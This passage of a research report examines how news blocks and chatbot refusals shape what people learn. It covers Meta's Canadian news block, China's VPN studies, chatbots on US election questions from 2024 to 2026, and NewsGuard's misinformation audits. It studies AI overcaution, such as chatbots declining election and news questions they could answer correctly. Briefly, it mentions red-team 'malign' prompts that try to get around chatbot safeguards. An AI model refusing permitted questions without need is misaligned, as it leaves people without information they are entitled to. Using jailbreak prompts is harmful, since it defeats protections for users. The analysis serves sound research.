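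The mix of sources still became worse for anyone who relied on Facebook, even if they saw no more false stories than before. This change mattered during the wildfires of summer 2023, when local outlets could no longer post safety information there. Government accounts remained visible, but according to Parker and colleagues, these accounts did not get enough information to people in small communities or do enough to counter misinformation.

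Political influencers were another possible replacement, but Parker and colleagues found no overall change in engagement with 183 Facebook pages belonging to politicians, commentators and campaign groups. Jeff Ballingall, who runs the right-wing meme page Canada Proud, told Reuters that clicks had surged since the block, but his experience does not seem to have been typical.

Influencers had a large audience by 2025, though the block may have had little to do with it. During major news events between 2023 and 2025, they received 84% of the likes on Instagram that went to either influencers or news outlets. Influencers' share was 12% on TikTok and 89% on X, and outlets can post on both.

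Lavigne and colleagues also used a language model to classify the transcripts of about 160,000 political videos on YouTube and TikTok. Influencers gave no source for 76% of their material, compared with 31% for news organisations, and the influencers' videos were more emotional. Unsourced claims can still be true, but they are harder for viewers to check.

There is little sign that Canadians moved to fringe platforms. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (Pehlivan, Park and colleagues, 2025) excludes sites such as Parler and Truth Social from its data because surveys showed that hardly any Canadians used them.

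None of these studies measured how the block affected people's knowledge. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Canadian Information Ecosystem*, Canadians' political knowledge was low and falling, based on national surveys from 2018 and 2023. The block began in August 2023, so it can't explain a decline over the previous five years. People who rarely look for news may have learned less after Meta removed it from their feeds, but these surveys can't show whether they did.

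### Free access that students barely used

China offers better evidence of how blocking affects what people know, because researchers ran an experiment there. The government's filtering system, the Great Firewall, blocks many foreign websites. People can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their internet traffic through a computer in another country.

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them free access to the uncensored internet. Free access alone did not lead these students to seek out politically sensitive information, which suggests that the Great Firewall was not the only thing keeping them from foreign news.

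Some students also received temporary incentives to read blocked news, and they continued to read more of it after the incentives ended. They seem to have learned from a few months of reading that these sites were worth visiting, which they could not easily have known beforehand. The study's subtitle, *1984 or Brave New World?*, contrasts George Orwell's novel, in which the state hides the truth, with Aldous Huxley's, in which people have little interest in it.

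The reading changed what students knew and believed. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 13.7% more likely to know about foreign protests such as the Arab Spring. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy and government, and were 64% more likely to consider studying abroad. These are relative increases, so 42.4% could mean a rise from 20% of students to 28%, or from 50% to 71%.

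The students passed on a little of what they learned. Chen and Yang put their results into a simple model and concluded that China's censorship could survive even if many more citizens gained uncensored access, because few would look for the information and those who did would not tell enough people.

The encouragement is the most useful part of the experiment for people who design refusals. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association. A chatbot's redirect does this too, but much more weakly, because it names a source once and offers no reward for reading it. When Facebook pointed people to health authorities during the pandemic, about one in six clicked through. The students were young and attended university in the capital, so the same encouragement might have had less effect on other people.

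### How the Instagram block taught people to use VPNs

Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied what happened when China blocked Instagram on the mainland in late September 2014, as protests spread in Hong Kong. Millions of people were already using Instagram, whereas the students had grown up without the sites they could now open.

People looked for ways to get back on Instagram almost immediately. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*, an account from the time, reports that at one point on 29 September, members of one online forum were posting several new VPN tutorials a minute. By the next day, four of the 50 most popular free apps in China were VPNs. App rankings don't measure how many Instagram users gave up, but they show that many people tried to regain access.

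A VPN installed to reach one blocked site also opens the others. Hobbs and Roberts found a sudden increase in people from China using Twitter and Facebook, which the government had blocked for years. Some who had previously shown no interest in politics began to discuss the protests and interact with Chinese activists. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, because blocking a site that people used mainly for photos led some of them to political material the government wanted to hide.

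People might instead have installed VPNs to read about the Hong Kong protests, but the tutorials on the forum were for people who wanted Instagram back. The Open Technology Fund, which supports tools for evading censorship, also points out that these users could have installed a VPN at any time before the block but did so only afterwards.

Demand can also rise without the loss of a popular app. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022) found in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* that the pandemic led more people to get round the Great Firewall and reach sensitive subjects.

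Getting round a block does not guarantee better information. Twitter and Facebook carried news that Chinese media left out, but also many rumours, and the rise in their use doesn't show which the new users read. Chen and Yang's evidence is stronger on this point because they tested what students knew.

### When people replace what they have lost

Most Canadians either did not notice that news was gone or did little about it. A minority went directly to news sites. In China, many Instagram users learned to evade the block, while students who could already do so mostly ignored foreign news until someone encouraged them to read it.

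A sudden loss is not enough to make people search for a replacement. Meta removed news within days, yet a year later most Canadians still did not know it was gone. Facebook kept working and their feeds stayed full. Many had also never gone there for news. The Observatory reports that 40% of Canadians actively avoid news, which means much of what they learned had reached them by chance, and people rarely miss an article they were not expecting to see. Instagram's users in China, by contrast, found that an app they used every day had stopped working.

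People don't always look for information they know they are missing. The students in Beijing knew they could now open foreign news sites, but they had no habit of reading them and their daily routine hadn't changed. The Instagram block was sudden and obvious, and it interrupted something people did regularly. This probably explains why they installed new software, while many Canadians did not type in the address of a free news site. Close substitutes helped determine where people went after the Twitter suspensions and the shutdown of Parler, but they are of little use to someone who isn't looking for one.

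These cases come from two very different countries, and Instagram's users differed from Facebook's in many ways besides the kind of block they faced. Habit is therefore a plausible explanation that still needs a direct test.

If it is right, the effect of a chatbot's refusals should depend on how often the same person encounters them. An open refusal is sudden and easy to notice, but the assistant still answers the user's other questions, so after a single refusal many people would probably not look elsewhere. Someone who asks about the same political conflict every day and keeps getting refusals is more like Instagram's users. That person has a reason to find an assistant with looser rules, and may then use it for medical questions as well.

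## Chatbots and election questions, 2024 to 2026

Chatbot companies have been more open about refusing election questions than questions on any other subject. In 2024, Google's Gemini declined all election questions, and OpenAI's ChatGPT referred users to other sources for some of them. By the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, both chatbots were providing much of this information themselves. The change helps show what voters lost when chatbots declined to answer, and how good the answers were when chatbots began giving them.

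### Refusals and redirects in 2024

Google announced its restriction in December 2023, first for the United States and later for the rest of the world. Instead of answering questions about elections, Gemini referred people to Google Search.

Under OpenAI's narrower policy, ChatGPT referred people with practical questions about US voting, such as where to vote, to CanIVote.org, a website backed by the state officials who oversee elections (OpenAI, 2024). From Election Day, people who asked for results saw a message encouraging them to check news agencies such as the Associated Press (AP) and Reuters.

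Both companies had good reason to be careful. In January 2024, for *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), election officials and AI experts rated replies from five models, including Gemini, Claude and GPT-4, to questions that voters might ask. A majority of the raters judged half of the replies inaccurate. Proof News' article on the same tests, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, reports that Claude hedged on claims of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020, calling them "a complex political issue", although several official reviews had upheld Joe Biden's win there. A voter who followed a link to an official website was better off than one who relied on answers like these.

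By that summer, refusals looked more likely to withhold correct answers. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* covers 100 questions that researchers put to three chatbots in the two weeks before the UK general election of July 2024. Gemini often declined to answer. ChatGPT-4o answered correctly 78% of the time and Perplexity, a search chatbot, 83%. Their other answers were partly correct or false. If Gemini had answered about as accurately as the other two, most of the answers it withheld would have been correct. These figures don't prove that chatbots had improved since January, because the questions, country and rating method were all different.

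### What the redirect figures leave out

OpenAI reported that about 1 million ChatGPT replies directed people to CanIVote.org in the month before the 2024 US election. On Election Day and the day after, about 2 million more replies included a message about news agencies.

These are counts of replies, so a person who asked three times is counted three times. OpenAI did not say how many people followed the link. If users clicked it at the same one-in-six rate as Facebook's links to health authorities, 1 million replies would have led to about 170,000 visits to CanIVote.org. The true number could easily be higher, since someone who has just asked where to vote has more reason to click than someone scrolling through Facebook.

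Some of the 2 million replies may not have been refusals. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT election query redirects highlight concerns over AI's factual reliability* describes them as requests that OpenAI sent to news sources "rather than letting its AI system answer directly". OpenAI said only that the replies "included this message", so some may also have given a result.

OpenAI's figures don't show what people who ignored the message did instead. They could have turned on the television, asked another chatbot or opened a social media feed full of rumours. The Decoder also asked OpenAI repeatedly how often ChatGPT's search answers were wrong and got only vague replies, so outsiders can't estimate how many errors the redirects prevented.

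### How the companies came to answer

Gemini was still declining to answer election questions in January 2025. On the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, the Media Research Center, a conservative group, asked it for the time, date and place of the ceremony. *Google AI Undermines Trump's Inauguration in Latest Act of Defiance* (2025), published on the group's news site, NewsBusters, reports that Gemini said it could make mistakes and couldn't answer questions about elections and political figures, while ChatGPT and Grok answered.

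By September 2026, Google had changed its approach. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026) announced that the company was adding polling locations, registration deadlines and live results to the Gemini app and to the AI features in Google Search. The information came from state and local governments, the AP and Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting rules with election officials.

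OpenAI made similar arrangements with the same two organisations. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT gives deadlines and voting locations itself and links to official sources. Anthropic kept a form of redirect for Claude, with a banner beside the reply that points users to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service.

In 2024, OpenAI largely substituted links to official websites for answers. By 2026, users could get both. This removes much of the trade-off between answering a question and referring the user to an official source, provided that the answers are right and the links appear.

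### Fewer errors, but missing information

In *AI and Elections* (2026), States United, a US nonprofit that works on elections, compared ChatGPT with AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results.

In September and October 2025, researchers asked how to register and when the primary and general elections would take place in six states. They collected 497 replies and found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In January and February 2026, they asked a longer list of questions in three states, including how to vote by mail and who was running for governor. They collected 402 replies and found no errors.

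The fall in ChatGPT's error rate from 8.2% to zero is better evidence of progress than Google's error rate of zero, because ChatGPT kept writing full answers. On about 2 February, partway through the second round, Google began replacing many of its written election summaries with bare lists of links, which made no factual claims for the researchers to mark wrong.

Correct answers could still be incomplete. When the researchers asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, 88.9% of its lists omitted at least one declared candidate. Most of the omissions were in Arizona, where candidates were still entering a crowded race.

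ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 39.4% of its replies. When asked about the nearest polling place, it did so 88.2% of the time. Nobody can answer that question without the user's address, so ChatGPT had little choice but to send people to the state's lookup tool. On the other questions, which it could answer, the figure was 33.6%, even though some of its answers were incomplete.

### Where Google's lists of links led

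Google's lists are the closest these studies come to recording where a redirect points. States United scored them at 0% for recommending a state election website because they had no text recommending anything, but the lists did contain official links.

| Average number of links per list | Private browsing, no account | Account with a history of election-sceptic browsing |
|---|---|---|
| State government sites | 1.6 | 1.9 |
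| Trustworthy nonprofits | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Mixed or unreliable sites | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The remaining links went to news outlets, Wikipedia and other kinds of sources. The "mixed or unreliable" category combines sites known for misleading election claims with Reddit and YouTube, where election officials also post, so not every link in it was unreliable.

Google's results included far more links to government and nonprofit sites than to unreliable ones. The sceptic's account got nearly the same mix, which suggests that Google was not steering doubters towards sites that would confirm their doubts. States United had no data on which links people clicked, though, and a sceptic might pick out the one YouTube video on the list.

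The researchers also asked Google's AI why the format had changed. The answer listed accuracy, complaints from publishers and the wish to make AI search more profitable. States United treats this as the company's stated reasoning, but a chatbot's answer is not reliable evidence of why its developer made a decision.

### Harder questions and more mistakes

A larger study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation and extremism, found many more problems. Its results reached a wide audience in September through Nix's (2026) *Time* article, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*. For the study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) wrote 20 questions for each of ten states. In June 2026, they put every question to six models in both English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 replies. Fifteen questions per state were ordinary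 ones about voting. The other five contained a false or misleading claim, for example about voting machines or noncitizen voters.

For the ordinary questions, the researchers used official sources to write out everything a voter would need to know, then checked each reply against it. In English, 71% of replies were accurate and complete, and the other 29% were incomplete, outdated or wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues judged that 12% could seriously mislead someone trying to vote.

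Those two groups add up to 100%, so the models must have refused few, if any, of the ordinary questions in English. Gemini had declined many such questions two years earlier.

| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Drop in Spanish | Hedged on misleading claims, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 points | 4% or less |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 points | 18% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 points | 4% or less |
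| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 points | 4% or less |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | More than 20 points | 4% or less |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | More than 20 points | 22% |

Some of the mistakes could have caused people to lose their vote. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. Arizona gives voters five calendar days after the election to confirm a signature that officials couldn't match, but every model except Gemini gave the old, later deadline of five business days.

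The models handled false claims better, refuting 91% of them in English and endorsing 1%. They did best on specific stories about past election fraud, which journalists had already checked at length, and worse on vaguer worries. Five of the six failed to refute a misleading question about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's postal ballots) in North Carolina. The models therefore hedged most often where a voter would also have had the most trouble finding a clear correction elsewhere.

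These results probably make the chatbots look somewhat worse than they were for the average voter in November. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes and past controversies. They asked each model each question only once, and they reached five of the six models through developer connections that may lack the safeguards in the public apps. The tests also came before ChatGPT's Democracy Works feature launched. But a user who keeps pressing a false claim over several messages might get a weaker reply than these single questions did.

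### The last tests before the vote

In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, an NPR report from the eve of the election, McQue (2026) reported that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information. Chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates, which raised concerns that they could influence votes.

The *Washington Post* asked chatbots for complete voter guides, a harder task than States United or ISD had set. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises the newspaper's review of 3,000 guides. One ChatGPT guide for Missouri included a Senate seat that was not up for election. Given an exact address, the chatbots failed to find the congressional district 48% of the time. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, so they gave the right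 one about 41% of the time (0.52 × 0.78). Wilkins's article presents the 48% as an error rate, but failing to name a district misleads a voter less than naming the wrong one.

Forum AI's broader audit of news questions found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, May 2026).

The published error rates for 2026 run from zero to more than a third, mostly because the researchers asked different things. States United asked when the primary was, ISD asked about rules that had recently changed, and the *Post* asked for a whole ballot. The best policy for a chatbot probably also depends on the question. Local rules change often, a mistake can make someone lose their vote, and the official website is nearly always right, so it makes sense for a chatbot to direct users there even if it also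 answers. Any competent model can correctly give the result of a past presidential election, which doesn't change, so refusing to answer prevents almost no errors. Yet Google's search chatbot declined that kind of question six days before the midterms.

### The missing winner of the 2020 election

AI Mode is a chatbot inside Google Search, separate from the Gemini app. Late on 27 October 2026, a user of the social network Bluesky posted a screenshot in which AI Mode declined to say who won the 2020 presidential election. By the next day, many others had tried the same question.

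*Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) describes the replies from Google's AI Mode that caused anger. AI Mode named Donald Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024, but for 2020 it referred people to the official results from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees campaign finance. The writer Charles C. Mann got the 2020 and 2024 replies about a minute apart, with questions that differed by a single digit.

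The refusal did not extend to all of Google's products. Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, found that the Gemini app correctly named Joe Biden the same day. The refusal also did not seem to affect people abroad. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, collected tests by other journalists, who got direct answers when they connected through Canada, France, Russia or Taiwan. A reporter in Britain also got Biden's name until she made her connection appear to come from the United States.

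Google called the cause a "technical gap". It said AI Mode checks answers about recent elections against news articles or AP data, and answers about older ones against historical records, and that the check had failed for 2020. The 2022 Senate races had the same problem. AI Mode was naming Biden again by 6:35 p.m. Eastern time on 28 October.

Molloy's best guess is that the checking system broke and AI Mode fell back on a redirect. That would fit another screenshot from the same Bluesky user, in which AI Mode would not answer whether Senator Lisa Murkowski, who last ran in 2022, was up for re-election. Google's statement doesn't explain why the fault affected only American users. The company may apply the check only in the United States, but it hasn't said so, and nobody outside Google can confirm the explanation.

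### Why many people suspected a motive

Trump has claimed for years that he won in 2020, and courts have repeatedly rejected his case. AI Mode had not named the winner of the one recent presidential election whose result he disputes. Daniel Pearson, an editorial writer for *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, asked whether Gemini was trying to win a Republican primary. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather wrote that Google had "specifically prevented" its AI from naming the winner. Bode (2026) wrote in *Google AI Search Refuses To Say Who Won The 2020 Election* that the only possible explanations were gross incompetence and the "coddling of fascism".

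Google's recent actions made the political explanation easier to believe. The company gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and its subsidiary YouTube paid $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit he had brought. Google Maps also began showing US users his new names for the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario, although Google says it follows the federal database of place names.

A month earlier, the government's own chatbot had shown a similar pattern. The Trump administration launched America.gov, which runs on Grok and Gemini, in September. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that the chatbot answered some users' questions about the 2020 election and refused others. When Bode tried it in late October, it correctly named Biden as the winner.

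None of this shows that Google acted on purpose. The trouble with the 2022 Senate races is evidence against a plan to please Trump, because Google would have had no reason to block a question about Murkowski's seat if that were its aim. AI Mode also answered Molloy directly when she asked about Trump's impeachments and criminal convictions and about the attack on the Capitol, though some of those tests may have come after the fix.

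This kind of suspicion arises whichever party a refusal seems to help. When Gemini wouldn't give the time of Trump's inauguration in 2025, NewsBusters called the refusal an "act of defiance" against him. Gemini was then declining all election questions, but ChatGPT and Grok were not, and the contrast made Gemini's general rule look like a political choice.

### How a selective refusal can convey doubt

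A refusal can mislead people even when it contains no false statement. Molloy asked AI Mode yes-or-no questions about who won the 2016 and 2020 elections. It answered that Trump won in 2016 and that Hillary Clinton did not. When she asked whether Biden won in 2020, and then whether Trump did, it responded both times that she should look it up. Someone who saw all four replies could reasonably conclude that the 2020 result was less certain than the 2016 one.

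The strength of the signal depends on how often the assistant refuses other questions. Suppose a user believes that 900 of every 1,000 questions have settled answers and that the assistant declines 2% of those, or 18. The other 100 are disputed, and it declines 60% of those, or 60. Of the 78 refusals, 18 concern settled questions. A refusal therefore lowers the user's estimate of the chance that a question is settled from 90% to about 23%.

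Now suppose the assistant declines every election question. A refusal then carries no information about any particular election, so the user should still put the chance at 90%. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why Gemini's blanket rule in 2024 was less likely to cast doubt on a specific result than AI Mode's brief lapse in 2026, even though the blanket rule withheld far more information. Each remaining refusal could therefore do more damage as chatbots answer more questions, because it stands out.

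A refusal can make people doubt an election result only if they don't already know who won. Pearson, Mann and Hausfather knew, so the refusal changed their opinion of Google but not of the election. The people most at risk were those unsure about 2020, and they had little reason to post a screenshot. The public reaction is therefore good evidence that the refusal reduced trust in Google, but it provides little evidence about whether it made anyone doubt the result.

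AI Mode at least redirected users to good sources. The FEC's official results and the National Archives, which Katz's test also returned, both show that Biden won, so anyone who followed the advice would have learned the correct result. People who read only the reply would still have been in doubt.

### Where the users went

No one measured how many people followed the link to the FEC, how many tried another search and how many gave up. Google could probably find out from its own records. The fault lasted at least part of a day and apparently affected people in the United States but not in Canada, so the company could compare what the two groups searched for and clicked on next. It has not published such a comparison.

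Stanford researchers plan to audit which election questions different chatbots will answer, according to *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. The audit could show where chatbots still refuse, but researchers would need user records to learn what people do after a refusal.

The number of people affected is still limited. Wilkins cites a Pew survey from late October in which 8% of US voters said they had looked up election information with a chatbot. That figure probably excludes many who read an AI summary above their search results and didn't think of it as a chatbot.

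One account, a *New York Times* story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), does follow a voter after a refusal. Taylor, a liberal Democrat, was using Claude to prepare for the primary election in Los Angeles. After Claude turned down her first request, she asked it for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with voting strategically. Claude then gave her voter guides, described each race and advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. Taylor did not leave for another source because rewording a request can be enough to get help from a chatbot, which is not an option with a banned forum or a blocked website.

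## Accuracy audits as chatbots stopped declining news questions

Chatbots used to decline many questions about recent rumours, but they largely stopped doing so. Voters cannot check these rumours on an official website, as they can most election rules. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of websites, tested chatbots throughout the change and found that they repeated false claims almost twice as often afterwards. Its audits are the strongest evidence that declining protects users, but the headline figures leave out a lot.

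### How NewsGuard's audit works

For each audit, NewsGuard's analysts choose ten false claims spreading online about politics, health, international affairs or companies. They put each claim to every chatbot in three ways, for a total of 30 prompts per chatbot, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*. An "innocent" prompt is a neutral question about the claim. A "leading" prompt is a request for more details, worded as if the claim were true. A "malign" prompt is an attempt to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

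The analysts then sort the replies into three groups. A debunk refutes the claim. A misinformation reply repeats it, either confidently or with only a warning to be careful. A non-response, such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment", does neither.

That last group includes more than refusals. A chatbot whose training data ended before an event may truthfully reply that it has no information, and this is counted the same way as declining to discuss politics. The group also seems to include a chatbot that turns down a propagandist's request without correcting the claim, although no one seeking information is turned away in that case.

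The published rates combine all three prompt styles, so they don't show how often a neutral question got a false reply. Critics say the leading and malign prompts provoke errors. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls this "a feature, not a bug", because real users often have assumptions or an agenda.

### What replaced the non-answers

In August 2024, ten leading chatbots repeated the false claims 18% of the time and gave non-responses 31% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024). NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that a year later the same ten products answered every prompt, and 35% of their replies were false. The table converts these percentages into numbers of replies out of 300, from 30 prompts for each of the ten chatbots.

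| Reply | August 2024 | August 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 54 (18%) | 105 (35%) | +51 |
| Non-response | 93 (31%) | 0 (0%) | −93 |
| Debunked the claim | 153 (51%) | 195 (65%) | +42 |

As the 93 non-responses disappeared, false replies rose by 51 and debunks by 42, a split of 55% to 45%. These are net changes. The two audits used different claims, so no particular refusal can be traced to a later answer.

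NewsGuard (2025) also reports a broader "fail rate", which counts non-responses as failures. That rate fell from 49% to 35%, so the same figures can be reported as either an improvement or a decline in performance.

In 2024, 26% of the answers chatbots gave were false (54 of 207), well below the 55% of non-responses that later became false replies. This suggests that the chatbots tended to decline questions they would have answered wrongly, and if so, their caution was useful.

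Much of this pattern comes from one product, however. Perplexity had no non-responses in August 2024, when it debunked every claim, but a year later it repeated false claims in 14 of 30 replies (46.67%), according to The Decoder. The other nine chatbots replaced their 93 non-responses with 37 false replies (40%) and 56 debunks (60%). The share of their answers that were false rose only from 31% to 34%, so they produced more falsehoods and more corrections in roughly the usual proportions.

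Other chatbots changed less. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reports that Gemini's rate of false replies rose from 7% to 17%, while Claude's stayed at 10%. Mistral's was 37% in both years, according to Desmarais (2025) in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*. No chatbot gave any non-responses in 2025, so any that Claude and Mistral had given a year earlier must, on net, have been replaced by debunks.

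Gemini was given 30 prompts in each audit and gave two false replies in the earlier one and five in the later one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The effective sample is smaller than 30 because three prompts about the same claim are likely to draw false replies together.

### How much depends on the month

NewsGuard also ran the audit in other months, and the two August audits are an unusual pair. The table shows the rates from eleven audits, rounded to whole percentages. The audits from March to July 2025 also included the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

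| Audit | False | Non-response | Debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

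Comparing July 2024 with July 2025 supports the opposite conclusion from the headline. Non-responses fell by 24 points and false replies fell from 30% to 20%, while debunks rose from 41% to 75%. The worst month was December 2024, when chatbots still gave non-responses to more than a fifth of the prompts.

The final increase in false replies is also hard to attribute to the end of refusals. Between July and August 2025, false replies rose by 15 points but non-responses fell by only 5, so at least 10 points of the increase must have come from claims that chatbots would previously have debunked.

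In a straight line fitted to all eleven audits, each 10-point fall in non-responses goes with a rise of about 2 points in false replies and 8 points in debunks. Results vary so much from month to month that the true effect on false replies could be zero, and the models were also improving over the period. Still, this is a much better trade-off than the one between the two Augusts, when the fall in non-responses split into 55% false replies and 45% debunks.

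NewsGuard suggests that the news cycle causes some of these swings. July 2025 had fewer fast-moving stories than June, so fact-checkers had more time to publish corrections that chatbots could find. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) put the false share at just over 28% for eleven chatbots, close to the 27% average for the audits in the table.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells data for improving AI models and now runs NewsGuard AI, a news chatbot that it promotes by citing the 35% figure.

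### Why web search complicates the comparison

Several chatbots gained live web search between the two Augusts. NewsGuard treats the two changes as connected, and they are hard to separate. A chatbot without search can only decline or guess when asked about last week's news. Search lets it find a correction, but also the original falsehood on a site made to look like a newspaper.

In one example from August 2025, a Russian influence operation used AI-generated audio to claim that Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six of the ten chatbots repeated this as fact, and several linked to a network of pro-Kremlin sites.

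A chatbot without search might have declined that question or, at worst, repeated an outdated fact. But search can't be the whole explanation either, because Perplexity already used search in 2024, when its score was perfect. To separate the causes, researchers would need to give one model the same questions with search on and off, and with and without permission to decline.

Someone whose chatbot declined a news question might have searched the web and found the same falsehood in a well-known newspaper. The June 2025 edition of the *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) describes a false rumour that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. Six of 11 chatbots confirmed the rumour, as had the British newspaper *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au, both of which NewsGuard rates as generally reliable.

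NewsGuard did not measure what users read after a chatbot declined their questions. It criticised the chatbots' earlier refusals as well as their more recent errors, and The Decoder quotes its view that refusing "created the illusion of safety but left users in the dark".

None of the ten companies responded to NewsGuard's request for comment on the 2025 results, according to Axios.

### Chatbots compared with search engines in 2026

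A later test also covered search engines, the most obvious alternative to chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes an experiment that NPR ran with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026. They wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, all with web access, and NPR entered them into four search engines.

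NPR counted a chatbot's reply as a debunk if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. A reply that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood.

The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they failed completely in 12 of 180 replies (7%), while search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages (15%). On these questions, a user who turned to a search engine after a chatbot refused to answer would have been worse off on average.

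The comparison may overstate the reliability of both search results and chatbots. A page of search results passed if it had a single sound link, which the user might never have opened. Nearly a fifth of the chatbots' replies were muddled, and some of those could also mislead. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could not confirm the story.

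The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually debunked the claim, whereas Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk it. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions Bing had got wrong, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Microsoft had in effect replaced bad answers with silent refusals, and users who now see only the links are probably better off.

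Google objected that many of the "failed" replies gave useful context and links, and that the questions were too rare to represent normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. The second point is partly right, since few people ask why Ukraine bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. But a false answer would do the most harm to people who have just read such a rumour.

The good results don't prove that the chatbots had overcome the problems of 2025. NPR used no malign prompts, and some of the stories were months old, which had given fact-checkers time to respond. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered, compared with 76% of the others.

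### Before the fact-checkers publish

From February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They asked just before publishing their own article, when the question was hardest to answer. Full Fact (2026) found 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. All three corrected themselves after Full Fact published its article, but some errors about other stories persisted.

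Full Fact did not report how many replies it had checked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. Google said that the charity had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI also objected to the developer channel, and said that giving ChatGPT links to social media posts instead of the images themselves affected the results.

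Chatbots can be accurate on new stories. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reporting. The best got about 95% right, but accuracy fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong, according to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

A chatbot that refused to discuss the news would therefore withhold mostly correct answers. Caution makes more sense for a claim that no reliable source has yet examined, and even then the chatbot could say it found no confirmation. NewsGuard would probably count that reply as a non-response, but the reply would accurately tell the user the state of the evidence.

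### Errors, slant and state-controlled sources

The audits so far tested chatbots on known falsehoods. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models, asked about the news more broadly in *Introducing NewsBench*. It put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and collected 12,542 replies. Forum AI adjusted AI judges until they agreed with a bipartisan group of experts 86% of the time, then used them to grade the replies.

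About 30% of the replies contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT had the lowest rate, at 9%, followed by Gemini at 25%, Claude at 41% and Grok at 43%. This nearly reverses the order in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, where ChatGPT repeated false claims 40% of the time and Claude 10%. The models had changed between the two tests, and the tests measure different skills. A chatbot that is good at rejecting hoaxes can still get a date or a share price wrong in a long answer.

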